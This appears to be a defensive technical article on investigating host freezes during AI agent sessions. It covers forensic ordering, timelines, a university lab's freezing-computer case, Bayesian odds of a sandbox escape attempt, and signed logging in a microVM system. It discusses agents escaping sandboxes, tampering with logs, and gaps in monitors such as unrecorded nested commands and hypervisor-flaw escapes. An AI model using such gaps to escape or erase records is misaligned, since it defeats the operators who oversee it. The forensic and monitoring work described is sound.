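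If the machine still responds, official advice differs on what to do first. A joint advisory from five countries, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), recommends collecting logs and other data before taking any countermeasure. CISA similarly warns, according to TechTarget, that acting on affected systems too early can lose the contents of memory and alert the attacker. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) instead recommends cutting off outside access before collecting evidence, but warns that some hostile programs erase their traces when they lose the network.

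A virtual machine lets the operator avoid this conflict. The operator can pause the guest from the host, which stops every program in it at once, then save its memory and virtual disk before disconnecting anything. This works only if the host is still trustworthy.

Brezinski and Killalea advise collecting evidence in the order it disappears, starting with the processor's own storage, then main memory and the list of running processes, then temporary files, and finally the drive. On a hard-locked host, no ordinary program can read the processor's storage, main memory or the process list. The operator can still photograph the screen, which may show a kernel error, and save the management controller's log if the machine has one. If the server was set up for this in advance and the kernel can still respond, the controller may be able to send a signal that makes the kernel save a copy of memory.

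Brezinski and Killalea rank remote logs as longer-lasting than the drive, but a home router may keep only a few hours of history, so the operator should copy the router's log early. Every command the agent ran began as text in a model's reply, so the model provider may still have the last command even if the host never saved it. How long the provider keeps this data depends on the service and its settings.

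### What a reboot destroys

A restart clears main memory, so the operator loses the list of running processes, the open network connections, any decryption keys in use, any kernel messages that had not reached the drive, and any files in a memory-based file system.

Starting the installed system also changes the drive. The operating system may repair its file records, delete old logs and make a solid-state drive clear freed space, which usually makes deleted files unrecoverable. Any startup program an intruder left will run again. A command that corrupted a device's firmware may also have no visible effect until startup.

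Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting down before collecting the evidence, but a hard-locked machine eventually has to be reset or powered off. Pressing the reset button is better than pulling the plug, because the processor's record of a machine check may survive a reset but not a loss of power. The operator should then start the machine from a separate USB drive and copy the whole internal drive without running any of the programs on it. Brezinski and Killalea recommend making a second copy for the analysis, since opening files can change their recorded access times. If the drive is encrypted, the operator will need its recovery key.

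### Building a timeline

The agent's log, the host's log and the management controller may all use different clocks, so the operator needs to measure how far each clock is from the correct time. Suppose the agent's clock is 40 seconds fast and the controller's is correct. A command logged at 02:02:50 actually ran at 02:02:10, 20 seconds before a voltage alarm that the controller recorded at 02:02:30, but the logs show the command 20 seconds after the alarm. The operator can work out the difference between two clocks later from an event that both machines recorded, such as a login from one to the other. Time zones cause larger errors of the same kind, so Brezinski and Killalea advise marking each time as local or universal.

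The host's log usually ends shortly before the freeze because the system holds recent entries in memory before writing them to the drive. The last command in the log may therefore not be the last one that ran.

The operator then compares the timing of the agent's actions with events on the host. A single match is weak evidence, because an agent that runs a command every few seconds will nearly always have run one just before a freeze. Repeated matches, like those that led Alibaba's researchers to identify their ROME model as the source, are stronger evidence.

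### Signs of access to the host

If the agent got out, the host may show unexpected processes, changed files, unusual use of credentials or unfamiliar network traffic. A shell started by the hypervisor's own program is a particularly strong sign, because that program doesn't normally start one. A reset clears the list of running processes, so this evidence survives only if the host was recording new processes as they started.

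Changed files may include system programs, startup entries and lists of keys that permit remote login. The operator can compare system programs with the checksums their publishers provide. Credential records may show someone using a key that was never available in the sandbox. In network records, a connection to an unknown server is stronger evidence of a breach if it came from the host's own programs than if it came from the guest.

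All of these signs can have innocent explanations. CISA tells investigators to compare activity with a record of what is normal, and to check that a suspected intruder is not an administrator installing updates. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, also notes that anomalies can be harmless or malicious. On a developer's computer, an overnight update to the agent program could start new processes, change files and contact unfamiliar servers at once.

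An attack that froze the machine before gaining any access might leave no trace on the host. The operator should therefore also search the sandbox's disk for attack code, and the agent's log for attempts to find a way out.

### The swap test

Hardware tests come last because they heat the machine, write to its drives and usually require a restart. A drive that seems to be failing is a partial exception, since the operator should copy it before it gets worse.

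The swap test helps operators tell a fault in the machine from a fault in the workload. They run the suspect machine's workload on another machine, and a workload known to be safe on the suspect machine.

| Same workload on another machine | Known workload on the suspect machine | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Freezes | Runs normally | The workload: a software bug, exhaustion or an attack |
| Runs normally | Freezes | The suspect machine: its hardware, firmware or settings |
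| Freezes | Freezes | Something both share, such as a kernel version, or two separate faults |
| Runs normally | Runs normally | An intermittent fault, or a condition the tests did not reproduce |

The second machine should have the same kernel version and about the same amount of memory. Booting the suspect machine from a clean operating system on a spare drive helps rule out altered software. The operator should replay the recorded commands rather than give the agent the same instruction again, because the model may write different commands. If one of the recorded commands was an attack, the replay will repeat it, so the second machine must be expendable and have no network connection or real credentials.

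A test also has to run long enough for the fault to appear. If a machine freezes at random once every *T* hours on average, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without freezing is e^(−*t*/*T*), which is about 5% when *t* is three times *T*. A fault that appears once an hour on average therefore needs a test of about three hours, and one that appears once a month needs about three months.

### RRCHNM's freezing computer

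RRCHNM's *ibuypwr brick* shows how elimination works. RRCHNM is a digital history center at George Mason University. One of its computers, which ran virtual machines for a small cluster, froze four times in three days in April 2026. Despite the title, the computer worked again each time after staff erased its drives and reinstalled the operating system.

The staff suspected seven causes and ruled out all of them.

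| Suspected cause | Test or observation |
|---|---|
| Too little memory for the virtual machines | The computer froze again after staff gave them more |
| Full storage | At most 4.3 of 412 GiB was in use |
| Too little memory on the host | About 6 of 32 GiB was in use at the last reading |
| Networking software that did not suit the hardware | Virtual machines in the same cluster had run on the computer for long periods |
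| GPU passthrough | It froze after about 55 minutes with passthrough off |
| A bug in one version of the operating system | It also froze with a newer version |
| The IOMMU | It froze after about 47 minutes with this feature off |

Most of these exclusions are convincing. The reading of the host's memory is weaker, because use could have jumped after the last measurement.

On 6 May the staff replaced the startup drive and a small battery on the main board, and reinstalled the operating system on the new drive. The freezes stopped, but RRCHNM concludes that it did not definitively isolate the cause, because it had changed three things at once. It considers the old drive the most likely cause. Earlier reinstallations had not stopped the freezes, and a running computer does not normally depend on that battery.

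The computer's workload had also changed. Each April freeze followed a cluster software installation that wrote heavily to the drive. After the repair, the computer left the cluster and ran a single virtual machine with a language model. It may be stable because it no longer does the work that triggered the fault. RRCHNM described the computer's status on 8 May, two days after the repair, and wanted about 30 days without a freeze before considering the problem resolved.

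Changing several things at once obscures the cause only when the failure stops. In one April test, the staff used a newer operating system and turned off GPU passthrough at the same time. The computer still froze, which suggested that neither the older operating system nor passthrough was the cause. When the freezes stopped in May, any of the changes could have been the reason.

The staff also regretted erasing the drives after each freeze, since this destroyed most of the evidence. They never saved the old drive's health counters, and the computer had no management controller. They had tested software causes first because those tests were cheaper, but later decided they should have suspected the drive sooner. The cluster had two other computers, but RRCHNM doesn't describe moving the suspect computer's work to either one as a test.

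RRCHNM did not consider a break-in, and nothing in its account suggests one. The case shows how to narrow down technical causes, but not how to rule out an attack.

### Combining the evidence with odds

Operators can use Bayes' rule to combine several uncertain findings. They estimate the odds of an escape attempt before looking at the evidence, then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding. This ratio is the probability of the finding if the agent attempted an escape, divided by its probability if the agent did not.

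All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one in 500 freezes during agent sessions involves an escape attempt, so the starting odds are 1 to 499.

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an escape attempt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 499 | 0.2% |
| Suspicious device activity just before the crash | 50 | 50 to 499 | 9% |
| No hardware error recorded | 3 | 150 to 499 | 23% |
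| Unexpected process on the host | 100 | 15,000 to 499 | 97% |

The first ratio would be 50 if such device activity occurred in half of all escape attempts but in only 1% of other freezes. Even this strong clue raises the probability to only 9%, because escape attempts were so rare. The final 97% is the probability that the agent attempted an escape, not that the attempt succeeded or caused the freeze.

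Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent both when there is an escape attempt and when there isn't. This can easily be false. For example, a harmless firmware updater that started overnight would be an unexpected process and would also produce unusual device activity, so an operator who has already seen the activity should be less surprised by the process. If the last ratio is really 2 instead of 100, the odds become 300 to 499 and the probability is only 38%.

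The ratio for the missing hardware error also depends on the machine. It can reach 3 only if at least two thirds of the freezes with other causes leave a hardware record. That might be true of a server with good error reporting and few software crashes. On a typical laptop, most freezes leave no hardware record, whatever their cause, so the ratio would be close to 1.

The starting odds matter just as much. If only one freeze in 50,000 involved an escape attempt, the same three findings would give a probability of 23% instead of 97%. An agent taking a hacking test with its safeguards off should start with much higher odds than one renaming files. Nobody has published reliable figures for either case, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

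An operator can act before the probability reaches 97%. A 9% chance of an escape attempt may be enough to justify replacing the passwords and keys on the host, because that may take an hour, while a stolen key could do far more harm.

### Records outside the agent's reach

An agent that gains administrator rights on the host can change or delete its logs. To guard against this, NIST recommends constantly sending log data to a small number of separate servers. The host should be able to add entries on those servers but not alter old ones, or an intruder could use the host's access to erase the copies too. Sending records immediately also preserves more of what was logged just before a hard lock. Regular readings of memory use and temperature are worth including because they help distinguish a gradual shortage from a sudden failure.

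*Tracekit Box* describes a stricter system, in which each job runs in a microVM with no network card and everything that leaves the microVM passes through a program on the host. Before this program starts a command, opens a connection or writes a changed file to the user's project, it asks a separate program, the signer, for permission. The signer allows or refuses the action and digitally signs a record of its decision with a key that the agent cannot reach. The records form a chain in which each depends on the one before it, so anyone who later checks the chain can detect a changed record.

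In a demonstration, an operator tried various ways out of the microVM by hand. The system recorded 102 entries, including 46 decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. It refused two connections, one to a website that nobody had approved and one to an internal address that cloud servers use to obtain settings and credentials. After a crash, such a record would show the order in which an agent had tried to reach things outside its sandbox. The developers have not yet tested the system against a capable agent that is trying to escape.

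The record has limits as evidence. If the host starts a script that runs a hundred other commands inside the microVM, the signer records only one command. The developers put no monitor inside the microVM because the agent could tamper with it. The record also covers only permitted routes out, so an agent that escaped through a flaw in the hypervisor could act on the host without going through the signer.

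The first version is also poorly suited to a hard lock. The signer has to run on the same machine as the microVM, so both stop when the host freezes. The host program needs a token to complete the record, but it keeps that token only in memory. After a crash, the signer still has the unfinished record, but the user cannot export it in the usual form. In all the published examples, the signer also runs under the same user account as the host program, so another program under that account could create false records. The developers plan to support a signer on another machine, which would address much of this weakness.

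### What a missing log can and cannot show

A missing entry may mean that an event did not happen or that nothing recorded it. To help operators distinguish these cases, Tracekit Box refuses further commands and connections if the signer stops responding. If it cannot save an essential record, it stops the microVM and tries to record how many entries it lost. A logging fault can therefore interrupt legitimate work.

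A missing log entry is useful evidence only if the monitor was working and would probably have detected the event. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of unexpected host processes, rarely raises false alarms and was running until the freeze. If it recorded nothing, the odds that such a process existed fall by a factor of about ten. If the monitor had stopped an hour before the freeze, the lack of an entry provides almost no evidence about that hour. If the monitor sends a short message every minute, the operator can see when it stopped.

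The timing of the gap also helps operators tell a breach from a fault. A few missing seconds before a hard lock are normal. If the log stops an hour before the lock while the machine is still working, someone may have turned logging off, the drive may have been full, or the logging program may have crashed. Entries that exist on the log server but not on the host are stronger evidence that someone deleted them, once the operator has ruled out routine clean-up and a damaged file system.

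An operator can detect a missing entry in the middle of a chain of records. If someone removes entries from the end, the remaining ones still fit together, so the operator needs a later record kept elsewhere, such as a signed count of the entries, to detect the removal.

### Where official guidance fits

Official guidance is better suited to finding an intruder than to diagnosing a crash. CISA's playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity that could amount to a major incident, and excludes incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behavior. It would therefore not normally cover an agent that crashes a host by accident, or a failing power supply. But the operator may not know which kind of event occurred until the investigation is nearly over.

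NIST recommends monitoring hardware and software for signs of "tampering, failure, or compromise" and looking for the underlying cause of an incident. This guidance is general and does not explain how to test a suspect machine, so an operator needs to combine it with ordinary hardware diagnosis, such as the swap test. The order matters because a technician who replaces a drive and reinstalls the system may destroy evidence that a security team needs.

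NIST also accepts that investigating thoroughly can conflict with returning to normal work quickly. After a single freeze on a personal computer with no other suspicious signs, it is usually enough to save the logs and the agent's session, check the drive's health and watch for a second freeze. A full investigation is worth the effort if freezes recur, the host held valuable credentials or the agent's log shows attempts to escape the sandbox.
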